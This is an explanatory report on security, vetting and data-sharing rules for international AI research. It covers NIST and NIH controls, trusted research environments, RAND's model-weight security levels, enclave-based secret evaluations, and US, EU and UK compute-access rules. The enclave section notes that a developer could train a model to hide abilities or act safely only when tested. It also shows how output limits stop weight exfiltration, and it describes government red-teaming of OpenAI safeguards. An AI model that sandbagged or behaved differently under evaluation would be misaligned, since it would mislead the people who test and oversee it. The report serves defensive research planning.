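NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024), or SP 800-171, provides a more detailed checklist for sensitive government data. It covers information that is not secret but that a law or government policy requires people to protect. The current revision has 97 requirements in 17 groups, including access, system configuration and incident response, according to Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev. 3 Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems*. Universities often refer to 110 requirements, the number in the previous revision.

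Until recently, the standard mainly affected universities with defence or NASA contracts, according to CASC (2025), an association of academic computing centres. NIH then applied it to people who use its restricted genetic data. Since 25 February 2026, it has covered every download from NIH's controlled-access repositories, according to USC Department of Contracts and Grants' *NIH Security Best Practices for Users of NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026). Many medical AI projects therefore now have to meet the standard.

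The German hospital's scans do not fall under this rule because they do not come from NIH. If the team added a restricted NIH collection to test its model on more patients, the American cluster would have to comply. The Toronto group would have another option, because NIH lets users outside the United States who can't meet SP 800-171 follow the international security standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 instead. The Shanghai partner could not use the data because NIH has barred institutions in China and five other countries from these repositories since April 2025.

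The team also could not simply put the NIH data in its shared folder. Stony Brook University's *Working with NIH Controlled-Access Data* says that only people authorised for the project may access the data, and that outside collaborators may need NIH's approval through their own institutions.

WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* calls the controls "time consuming and expensive". The researcher and the university must both attest that they will keep the data in a compliant system, and the university faces legal risk if they don't. The attestation shows only that the university says the controls are in place, not whether they would stop a capable intruder.

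### Logs, software and what leaves

Logs help staff discover attacks that other defences missed. NIST advises operators to collect the whole cluster's logs in the management zone and forward the important ones to a monitoring system, which may be elsewhere. An intruder who controls the cluster then can't easily erase the evidence. Staff still have to read the logs, or at least the alerts. UNC6508 changed its victims' email rules to forward messages to an outside account, and an alert about any new forwarding rule might have exposed the group much earlier.

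Guo and Tomlinson argue that occasional audits are inadequate for AI because data and models change so often. They want automatic records every time someone handles the data, from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. Few universities could keep such complete records, but most could record who copied the scans and the weights.

Software vetting protects against attacks like the one on PyTorch in 2022. It is a big job because a single package can depend on many others. According to NIST, a common scientific data library depends on seven other packages, and a data-mining package depends on 150. Users of research clusters don't routinely check their code for known vulnerabilities, and usually fix performance problems first.

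The operator can keep a local store of approved packages and block installation from anywhere else. Each package has a fixed version and a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash. An installer that used only this store would not have fetched the false PyTorch component from the public index. But a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone approved it, so if the approved file was malicious, every copy will be too.

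The same store can hold outside models in file formats that cannot run commands, but a file check won't reveal whether someone has trained a model to behave badly.

Finally, operators can control what data leaves their systems. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that high-security centres limit the speed of outgoing data. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about 13 days to send out a 140-gigabyte model, long enough for someone to notice. The limit is much less useful for small models. If the X-ray model has 100 million weights at two bytes each, the 200-megabyte file would take less than half an hour to send. The list of its weaknesses might take a second. Speed limits therefore suit companies with enormous models better than they suit most university projects, where someone has to inspect the outgoing files.

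### Trusted research environments

A trusted research environment is a closed workspace where approved researchers analyse sensitive data, and nothing leaves until a checker has approved it. The German hospital could keep its 400,000 scans in one and let the American professor work on them through a remote desktop, with no way to download the files.

Many of these environments follow the Five Safes, a framework from Britain's Office for National Statistics. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) defines most of the terms in the table below, which applies them to the X-ray team.

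| Safe | What it means | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
| People | Researchers have training and authorisation | Approve named members of the team |
| Projects | The project has approval and uses the data appropriately | Allow the agreed study, but not a separate commercial product |
| Settings | The workspace prevents unauthorised use and transfers | Provide a remote desktop without internet access |
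| Data | Researchers get only what they need, with identities removed or disguised | Remove names and dates of birth |
| Outputs | Results do not reveal anything about individuals | Check every table, graph and model before release |

*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) stresses that the five safes together determine the risk. A hospital with a limited budget can therefore concentrate on some of them. If the workspace is secure and the researchers are well vetted, the hospital can give them more detailed data than it would publish. This arrangement depends on checking results before release, because released results reach people the hospital has not vetted.

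Checking a table is fairly straightforward. If it shows that only one patient in a small town has a rare disease, the checker can merge the town with its neighbours. The checker also has to compare tables. If one table counts 11 patients and another counts the 10 of them who are under 90, the two tables together reveal that one patient is 90 or older. Statisticians have long experience with these problems.

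A trained model is much harder to clear for release. It may contain millions of numbers that together can retain information about the patients in the training data, even though no single number corresponds to a particular patient. A few types of model store some training records directly. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that research environments lacked mature methods for handling this risk, and warned that a model isn't safe just because a checker can't see anything revealing in it.

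In a well-known attack called membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. This alone can be harmful. If a hospital trained the model only on lung cancer patients, knowing that someone's data was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

The simplest version works because models usually do better on examples they have seen before. Suppose the X-ray model is right about 99% of its training scans and 85% of new ones. An attacker has a mixture of scans, half of them from the training set, and knows the correct diagnosis for each. The attacker guesses that a scan was in the training set whenever the model gets it right. This guess is correct for 99% of the training scans and 15% of the others, or 57% overall. That is only a little better than chance, but stronger attacks also use the model's confidence and can be much more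 accurate about unusual patients.

Checkers can run such attacks before approving a release. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free software package that simulates a range of attacks on a finished model and reports how well they work. Testing a model this way is much better than looking at the file, but a model that survives known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

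Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one patient. Developers add random noise during training, so that removing one patient's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number they choose. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, and an attacker who starts with even odds can correctly guess whether a patient was included at most 73% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate, and a hospital may not accept a model that misses more tumours.

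The hospital could also refuse to release the model. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out that other scientists then can't reproduce the results. Many environments have too few people to check outputs, so even a safe model may wait a long time for approval. The X-ray team should ask how the hospital will judge the model before training starts, because the answer may affect which kind of model to train.

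### Five levels of protection for model weights

Companies with very valuable models worry that someone will steal the weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, briefly describes SL1, SL3 and SL5 in similar terms.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example |
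|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Someone trying out leaked passwords |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | A criminal who wants free processor time |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | An employee copying files for a start-up |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | A long espionage campaign against many institutions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An intelligence agency determined to get one particular model |

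RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts then judged how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker groups but feasible for at least one of the stronger two. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hackers and the danger from insiders, but agreed much less about what leading states can do. The upper security levels are therefore informed estimates, and no public test has shown that a system built to SL5 would keep such a state out.

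RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one weakness, and international projects routinely create such copies. If four partners each keep a copy of the weights, and each copy has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 18.5%. Spending heavily on only the best-protected site would leave most of this risk in place.

Most systems are probably well short of SL5, the top security level. A 2025 report found that neither existing data centres nor AI companies could keep state-level attackers from stealing model weights (TIME, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 study, has called for a national effort to reach SL5 (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*), and a task force at the Institute for Security and Technology is working towards a standard for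 it (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). Some of the measures, such as constructing the building and buying suitable hardware, require years of planning.

More recent work is a little more optimistic. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 centres for running finished models can be built now with proven technology. They would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and strict barriers between parts of the system. They would also have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter. Those conditions might suit an emergency service that runs the same model every day, but they would be very frustrating for researchers, who change their software constantly.

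Protecting the ideas behind a model would be even harder. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation. Keeping such techniques from the most capable states could require isolated sites, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. An open international collaboration could not operate under those rules, so a project that needs SL5 should probably not be run as an open collaboration across countries.

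The X-ray team doesn't need it, because the team plans to publish its model and a state could build a similar one for far less than a top-priority operation would cost. Security between SL2 and SL3 would be reasonable, mainly to protect the patients' scans from criminals and insiders.

### A secret model, a secret test and a machine abroad

Sometimes two partners need to work together using material that each keeps secret from the other. Suppose a laboratory in country A has a secret model, and an institute in country B has a secret set of questions to test whether the model gives dangerous answers. The laboratory won't send the model because the institute could copy it, and the institute won't send the questions because the laboratory could train the model to pass, even by accident. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer who knew the questions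 could train a model to hide its abilities on them, or to behave safely only during the test.

They agree to use a machine in country C that supports confidential computing. Its processor can create an enclave, a protected area designed to hide programs and data from everyone else, including the company that runs the machine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describe slightly different versions of the procedure, which goes roughly as follows.

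When the operator in country C starts the enclave, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in main memory. The laboratory encrypts the model and the institute encrypts the questions, each with its own key. The operator can store the encrypted files but cannot read them.

**Measurement.** As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. These hashes are fingerprints of everything from the firmware (the software built into the hardware) to the testing program. If the software is open and always compiles to exactly the same file, the laboratory and the institute can each build it themselves and calculate the expected fingerprints.

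**Remote attestation.** The processor produces a report containing the fingerprints and a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the enclave can open. It signs the report with a secret key derived from numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. The laboratory and the institute each supply a random number to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. They then check the signature, the random number and the fingerprints.

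**Key release.** If everything matches, and only then, the laboratory encrypts the key to its model with the enclave's public key and sends it. The institute does the same with the key to its questions. If the operator had secretly changed the testing program, the fingerprints would differ and neither partner would send its key.

The enclave decrypts the model and the questions in protected memory and runs the test. Schnabl and colleagues also isolate the test from the rest of the enclave's software, in case either partner has supplied malicious code. This isolation matters because the partners may also want to hide parts of their programs from each other. Trask and colleagues allow this if the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

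**Output checking.** The enclave releases only what the partners have agreed on. Without this rule, the institute could write a "test" that prints the model's weights. A single score from 0.0% to 100.0% has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits of information. At that rate, stealing a 140-gigabyte model would take more than 100 billion runs. Written answers carry much more information, and with enough of them someone could train an imitation of the model.

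**Deletion.** The operator shuts the enclave down, and the processor destroys the memory key. Any encrypted files left in country C can't be read without the partners' keys.

Trask and colleagues tested this in practice by running Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model whose weights are secret, on questions from the AILuminate safety test that had never been given to any model. Staff at AVERI, an American organisation that audits AI, encrypted the questions and then decrypted and judged the answers. The researchers also used a private set of questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. This is real progress from a 2024 trial involving Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute. That trial used only GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of test data.

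In the Gemini test, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, so the machine was not neutral. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, which meant AVERI had to trust Google more than the ideal procedure would require. AVERI also could not inspect all the code, because rewriting Google's software to use only open components would have been too much work. AVERI knew about this and accepted it. The test shows that the technology works with a commercial model, but not yet that it can protect one partner from another who also runs the machine.

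### Whom the partners still have to trust

The laboratory and the institute no longer have to rely on each other's promises of secrecy, but they must trust the processor's manufacturer. Some of the lowest-level software is closed, and anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing secrets could forge a report. They must also trust that the manufacturer won't work with the operator against them. If the manufacturer is based in country A, the institute may wonder what country A's government could order the manufacturer to do. They have some choice of supplier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists Nvidia, Google, Graphcore and China's Huawei among the companies that have built or announced versions of confidential computing.

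Schnabl and colleagues point out that using processors from two manufacturers would make a false result easier to detect, but a flaw in either processor could leak the secrets.

The institute also has to trust that the laboratory supplied the right model. The fingerprint shows that the test ran on a particular file, but not that the laboratory's customers use the same one. Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the public service in an enclave too, so that every answer comes with proof of which model produced it. The operator has to trust that a program it can't watch won't attack the machine. The operator can still switch the machine off, which encryption can't prevent.

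According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, confidential computing is designed to stop hostile software, not someone with physical access to the machine, so users have to judge the site's security separately. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published hardware attacks, some of which let a person with physical access read protected data or obtain the keys that sign attestation reports. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws, but the laboratory and the institute should still ask who can enter the room in country C, because confidential computing reduces the number of people they have to trust but doesn't remove the need to trust the data centre's guards.

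The laboratory would still have to find out whether sending encrypted weights to country C legally counts as an export.

### Choosing how to share

In a simpler arrangement, the laboratory could have sent the institute a copy of the model, or kept the model and let the institute send it questions over the internet.

| Option | Security | Cost | Speed | Scientific freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a copy | The owner loses control of it for good | Low, if the recipient has suitable processors | Fast once it arrives | Highest; the recipient can examine and change everything |
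| Give remote access | The owner keeps the file but can usually see what the partner does | Moderate | Fast to start, though output checks can cause delays | Limited to what the owner allows |
| Run a protected joint computation | Neither partner sees the other's secrets, if the hardware and code are sound | High, mostly for preparation | Slow to arrange; the run itself can be fast | Lowest; the partners can run only what they agreed on |

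The speed and cost of the protected run depend heavily on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on ordinary processors without AI chips. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without the protection. At those speeds, a test with 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 30 hours instead of 17 minutes. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics processor. The same number of ordinary processor cores without the enclave cost $2.61, about 22 times as much as the graphics processor, and adding the enclave roughly doubled that. The researchers also had to compress the model to make it fit, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. The model that passes a safety test may therefore not behave quite like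 the one people use.

On newer graphics processors, the protection adds less than 5% overhead, according to Trask and colleagues, although the figure comes from engineers at Nvidia, which sells the processors. Their test used one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. They expect to need protected clusters for the largest models. For now, they say, the main bottleneck is that people have to negotiate legal agreements and review code.

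Sending a copy of the model is still best for some research. A scientist who wants to know why a model gives dangerous answers may need to look at its internal signals or change them, and a fixed testing program doesn't allow much exploration. Companies rarely give outsiders such access to their best models, so these studies tend to depend on a close relationship with a company or on models that are already public.

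The X-ray team can use different options for different parts of its project. It can give every partner a copy of the training code, since it plans to publish the code anyway. The scans can stay in the hospital's trusted research environment, where the Americans train the model remotely. For a final test on other hospitals' patients, the team could send the model to each hospital and collect only the scores. MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, already works this way. The team would need an enclave only if it wanted to keep the model secret from those hospitals.

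## What do shared AI facilities demand of foreign users?

If the X-ray team's model outgrows the university cluster, the team can apply for time on a publicly funded supercomputer. The main programmes in the United States, the European Union and Britain all limit what foreigners can do. Most consider where a researcher's institution is, but the US Energy Department, which owns many of America's fastest machines, also asks where each user was born.

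### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission to combine the Energy Department's supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models into a single research platform. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Executive Order 14363, calls for "the highest standards of vetting" for users. It also requires the department to set uniform security rules for collaborators outside the federal government, who must comply with export controls and privacy law. Its only sentence on foreign partnerships directs the president's science adviser to identify opportunities for them "to the extent appropriate".

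Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that the order did not specify who could use the platform or how they would be vetted. The department has since answered much of this through its access rules for individuals and contract terms for the teams it funds.

### How the Energy Department checks a foreign user

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order dated 31 March, sets the rules for individuals. They apply to unclassified work across the department, not just to Genesis. They also cover remote access, so someone who logs in from Toronto needs approval much as a visitor does.

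If the Toronto programmer was born in Shanghai and is now a Canadian citizen, the programmer counts as Canadian under the export rules. The Energy Department would treat the same person as a Chinese national, because its definition covers anyone who was born in a "country of risk", is a citizen of one or works for one of its institutions. If a person has ties to several countries, the strictest rules apply.

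The programmer needs a host at the laboratory who understands the work and takes responsibility for the programmer's conduct. The request must explain what the programmer will use, why, and which of the department's programmes will benefit. The programmer also fills in a questionnaire with every email address and phone number, and ten years of work history without gaps. Counterintelligence staff then ask other government agencies whether they have any information about the programmer. The department recommends allowing at least 45 days for this. Only a US citizen can approve the request, and the approval lasts at most two years.

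A colleague born in Toronto with no ties to a listed country would have a much easier time. For ordinary work on a nonsensitive subject, the colleague would submit a CV but wouldn't need a background check, and could get approval for up to four years.

Some topics require a further review. The department keeps a Science and Technology Risk Matrix of emerging technologies that it wants to protect but that secrecy rules and export controls don't cover. If the programmer's work fell in a restricted part of the matrix, the laboratory would have to explain how the access benefits the United States, and an under secretary or a delegate would make the final decision. Researchers with a standard user agreement at one of the department's scientific user facilities, which include its open supercomputing centres, are exempt from this review unless the facility is at a nuclear weapons laboratory. People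 from countries of risk still need the background check first.

The rules are strictest at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot enter non-public areas there unless the government certifies to Congress that the visit is in the interest of national security.

The laboratory can also withdraw access early. The programmer must report a change of job within 30 days. If the laboratory receives new information about the risk, it has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke access, and the user could keep a working account during that time. If it suspends access, it has another 45 days to reach a final decision.

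These checks apply to anyone who gets access, whatever their seniority, so they cover people whom the training rules miss. They are weaker against someone who becomes a risk after arriving. Linwei Ding began copying files three years after joining Google, so a background check at the start would probably have found nothing. It is also hard to judge how strictly laboratories apply the rules, because staff must record refusals and cancellations in a central internal database that only US citizens may use.

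### What funded teams have to accept

Teams seeking Genesis funding face separate conditions. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) told applicants for the first $294 million that a foreign institution could join a team but not lead one. It said successful applications show in detail that the foreign partner has skills or resources that no potential American partner has. Individual investigators did not have to be US citizens or permanent residents.

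The contract terms are stricter than the advice to applicants. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), in the version posted on 2 July, bars foreign entities from receiving an award or a share of one unless the department grants a waiver. It also requires all the work to take place in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise in writing. The two documents are compatible if a foreign partner can apply and then seek a waiver, but a German hospital that had read only the advice might reasonably have expected a simpler process. It would need one waiver to receive federal money and another to do its share of the work in Germany.

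Security reviews continue after the award. Teams have to report most changes to their disclosures within 15 business days and send the department a yearly list of everyone on the project. Anyone who joins later in a role that requires disclosures needs approval before starting. If the department finds a risk, it can restrict access to data, require the team to drop a person or institution, take back a payment or end the agreement. Teams cannot appeal the outcome of a review.

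Under the version of the agreements that the Department of Energy posted on 31 March, a team that keeps its results proprietary may not share unpublished data with foreign-controlled organisations for two years after the project ends, unless the department approves. For organisations under the control of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Belarus, the ban has no end date. A free public licence is exempt from the two-year limit. The X-ray team could therefore post its weights publicly on the day the project ended, but would need permission to send an unreleased copy to its German partner. These terms make some sense if the aim is to give American companies a head start, but they do little to keep the model secret.

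Teams that work with a national laboratory must also keep training logs, records of where data came from and a history of model versions, in enough detail to reproduce the results and carry out a safety audit. Remote users can connect only from approved devices under approved identities. Nobody may hand over personal or health information without written authorisation, so the hospital's scans would need a specific agreement even with the patients' names removed. The partners mostly audit themselves, although the department can cut off funding.

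### The partnership with Japan

Japan became the first international partner in the Genesis Mission on 4 June 2026. According to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*, 11 joint teams from 12 American national laboratories and 12 Japanese research institutions will work on fusion, quantum information, biotechnology, materials, particle physics and autonomous laboratories. The teams will have access to the department's supercomputers and to Japan's Fugaku supercomputer.

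Each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years, for a total of $1 billion. The Department of Energy makes this subject to future appropriations, so the funding is not guaranteed.

The announcement focuses on money, machines and research topics, so the department's ordinary access rules presumably apply to Japanese users. Under those rules, if a project is covered by a formal agreement between governments, researchers from the partner countries can receive information the project produces without an individual access request, as long as the participants have agreed to share it. They still need approval to enter a laboratory.

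The allowance could save Japanese teams a lot of paperwork, but the requirements still depend on where each person was born. RIKEN, one of the Japanese institutes in the partnership, employs many scientists from abroad. If it sent two people to an American laboratory, the one born in Osaka might need little more than a CV, while the one born in Beijing would need the full background check. Some members of a joint team could therefore start late.

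### The state of the platform in late 2026

The platform has many users but isn't finished. By the summer of 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined, and the department had launched the American Science Cloud, which connects the laboratories' computing, data and models. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that the first funding round gave 342 organisations access to it. Design slides from the Department of Energy (2026) include login checks, access control and secure enclaves, but they don't show that all of these work. In September, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the programme's main web page, still described the platform as something the mission "is building".

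Companies play a large part in the Genesis Mission. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that 11 companies had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia. More companies than universities or national laboratories took part in the first 278 team awards. Their involvement increases the number of organisations whose staff and systems have to be trustworthy.

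In a November interview, Genesis Mission leader Darío Gil described a vision of an "Internet of Science" (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The internet grew by letting almost anyone connect, but the present access rules do not allow that.

The executive order requires an annual report to the president, with the first due by 24 November 2026. It must cover the platform's capabilities, its users, any training for students and the scientific results. The order does not specifically require the number of people refused access, accounts suspended or security breaches. Readers could use those figures to judge whether "the highest standards of vetting" are applied in practice.

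### Other public supercomputers

Researchers in the United States who don't work with the Energy Department can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NSF launched a pilot in January 2024, with other agencies and technology companies supplying computing time, data and models. A project's leader has to work at an American institution but doesn't have to be a citizen. The X-ray team's application would therefore have to come from the American professor rather than the German radiologist.

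The radiologist might still get an account as a member of the professor's project. That depends largely on who supplies the machine, because the NAIRR pilot uses university centres, national laboratories and commercial clouds, each with its own terms. The same person might pass the checks on one machine and fail them on another. The pilot has a secure branch for sensitive data, led by NIH and the Energy Department. The task force that designed NAIRR recommended in 2023 that it adopt the Five Safes framework.

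The EU's equivalent is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers together with its member countries. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI factories", which combine computing time with training and technical help, especially for start-ups and smaller companies. Under EuroHPC's 2021 regulation, the EU's share of computing time goes to users who live or work in a member state, or in a country associated with the EU's Horizon Europe or Digital Europe funding programmes. The governing board can make exceptions in justified cases if it takes the EU's interests into account.

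For the X-ray team, this reverses the American position. The German hospital could lead an application, and the American professor would need an exception. The Toronto group might qualify because Canada joined part of Horizon Europe in 2024, although individual calls for applications can set narrower terms. Eligibility under the regulation depends on where users are, not where they were born, so a Chinese citizen on the hospital's staff would count as a user in Germany. The centre that runs the machine still opens the accounts and has to follow its own country's export controls and sanctions.

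Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. UKRI awards time on them to projects with a leader based in Britain. Foreign colleagues join through that leader, which leaves the leader's university to do much of the checking under the research security principles UKRI attaches to its funding.

The British system has a gap for remote users because the government certificate for sensitive subjects is part of the visa process. A doctoral student who moves from Shanghai to Bristol may need one, but a student who logs in to Isambard-AI from Shanghai needs no visa and so no certificate. Export controls may still apply to what the student can see, but the university has to recognize this itself. The Energy Department's rules handle remote use better because they treat a login as a separate form of access.

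### Data as a second gate

A researcher who meets all these requirements may still be unable to use the data. NIH, for example, bans Chinese institutions from its restricted collections, so the Shanghai partner could not use them even on a cluster where it had a valid account.

The Justice Department's wider rule on bulk sensitive data about Americans took effect in April 2025. It restricts deals that would give access to people or organisations tied to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The thresholds depend on the kind of data. The rule applies to deals involving the health records of more than 10,000 Americans or the genomes of more than 100. Records count towards these thresholds even if names have been removed or the files are encrypted.

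The German hospital's 400,000 scans fall outside the rule if the patients are not Americans. If an American hospital added scans of 12,000 patients, the team would have to check whether the rule applies. But the rule mainly covers sales, licences and similar commercial deals, and certain employment, supply and investment agreements. It generally does not cover co-authors who exchange data for a joint paper without payment or other benefit. If Shanghai's $60,000 for the visiting student came with a promise of access to the scans, however, the arrangement would look more like a sale.

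The rule also exempts work under a federal grant, because the funding agency can set its own conditions. An NIH-funded project may therefore be exempt from the Justice Department's rule but still have to follow NIH's. A privately funded project is often subject to the Justice Department's rule but not to NIH's.

A user's location also matters, because the Justice Department counts anyone in the United States as a US person. The doctoral student from Shanghai could therefore normally work with the American scans while visiting the lab. After the student went home, the same login could put the university in breach if it gave access under a covered agreement, so the university has to close the account when the student leaves.

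#### UCLA's review process

Universities have to turn these rules into instructions for their staff. The Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026) reports that on 23 October 2026, two vice chancellors at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced a review process for data that researchers want to share with the six countries. They described the federal requirements as a ban on sharing sensitive personal information, government-related data and biological samples with people or organisations associated with those countries. They also encouraged researchers to set up contracts before transferring materials and to consult the export control office before engaging with sanctioned countries.

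That description is simpler and considerably broader than the Justice Department's rule because it leaves out the thresholds, the focus on commercial deals and the exemption for federal grants. Its simplicity makes it easier to obey, but a researcher who reads only the announcement could reasonably conclude that a harmless exchange with a colleague in Beijing is illegal, and never submit it to a review that may well approve lawful projects.

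UCLA made its announcement about 18 months after the Justice Department's rule took effect and did not immediately explain the delay to the student newspaper. More than a dozen other universities, including Cornell, had already taken steps to comply with the data rules. The announcement came four days after the Pentagon declared that all 30 universities in its review of foreign ties, including UCLA, had complied, though the timing may be a coincidence.

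### Joint tests by government AI institutes

Government AI institutes from different countries have worked together without giving each other access to their systems. In November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed an international network to study AI safety. In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages and whether it made up facts when summarising a text. Small differences in how each team ran a test changed the scores, which was useful to learn before anyone relied on another country's results.

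Singapore and Japan led a second exercise, which tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages. The institutes divided the languages among themselves and compared how well the safeguards worked in each. A third exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive data or help with fraud. Open-weight models made the first two exercises much easier to arrange because each institute could download its own copy, so nobody had to vet the others' staff or give them accounts.

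Proprietary models required more caution. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The companies gave the institutes access to the models but kept the weights. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then compared findings. The British institute kept some of its hacking challenges private so that the answers wouldn't end up in training data. The published reports gave overall results but left out details that might help someone misuse the models.

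OpenAI described a closer arrangement in September 2025. It had given British testers unpublished details of its safeguards against biological misuse, along with versions of its models that lacked some of the usual protections. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The American institute found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

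A foreign government team thus got deeper access to an American company's defences than a foreign university can easily get to an American supercomputer. It probably helped that the team was small, the purpose was narrow and the company could end the arrangement at any time. The X-ray team could copy part of this approach by inviting a few named outsiders to test its model for a fixed period, without giving them the weights or a general account.

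### How the conditions compare

In the table, "not visible" means that the rule is public but nobody regularly publishes figures on refusals, audits or withdrawals of access.

| Programme | Which foreigners can take part | Vetting and training | Where data and models stay | Who checks, and how access ends | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Individuals with approval; institutions with a waiver if they receive federal money | Depends on birthplace, citizenship, employer and subject; the department's training rule probably covers senior applicants | Work stays in the US unless the department agrees otherwise; limits on sharing unpublished results abroad | Laboratories can suspend users; the department can stop payments | Not visible |
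| NAIRR pilot | Members of a project with a US-based leader, if the supplier of the machine allows it | Varies by supplier | Varies; a secure branch handles sensitive data | Mostly the supplier, which can close accounts | Not visible |
| EuroHPC AI factories | Users in the EU or an associated country; others by exception | Varies by centre | On the host centre's machine during the work | Mostly the host centre, which can close accounts | Not visible |
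| UK AI Research Resource | Colleagues of a UK-based project leader | Largely up to the leader's university | On the British machine during the work | The operator and UKRI | Not visible |
| NIH restricted data | Approved users outside the six barred countries | NIH approves the project; the institution attests to its security | On a system that meets NIH's security standard | NIH can withdraw access | The ban is public; checks on compliance are mostly not visible |
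| Justice Department data rule | Depends on the deal, the type of data and the person's location | Universities and companies check their own deals | Some deals are banned; others need security measures | The Justice Department, through civil or criminal penalties | UCLA has announced its review process but no results |
| Joint tests by AI institutes | Government teams, by agreement | Negotiated case by case | Companies keep secret weights; anyone can copy open ones | The company or institute that grants access | Results are partly public; access terms mostly are not |

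## What do the restrictions cost, and what do they protect?

If the X-ray team drops its Shanghai partner, it loses a doctoral student, some ideas and perhaps the chance to test its model on Chinese patients. In return, nobody at Shanghai Jiao Tong sees the team's unpublished results a few months early. People who accept those facts may still disagree about whether to drop the partner, because they have different views on whether open research makes a country safer.

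### The case for open research

Scientific societies such as the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science have long defended open fundamental research. On security, they argue that a country stays ahead by making discoveries faster than its rivals. Researchers publish most university results within a year or two anyway, so secrecy gains little time, and it may drive away the people who would make the next discovery.

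Many of those people come from China. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) calculated that Chinese students earned 17% of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020. About 87% of Chinese graduates have stayed in the United States to work.

Openness also lets American scientists see what their Chinese colleagues are doing. According to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an analysis by the Australian security think tank ASPI, China produces nearly 40% of the world's research in 74 critical technologies, up from 13% in 2005. A country that cuts itself off from that much research may be caught unprepared by advances made elsewhere.

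*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues) offers some evidence that joint work is better. But successful scientists attract foreign partners more easily, so collaboration may not explain all of the difference. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that, before the recent investigations began, American life scientists with Chinese co-authors published 5.9 papers a year, compared with 3.0 for those whose foreign partners were all from other countries.

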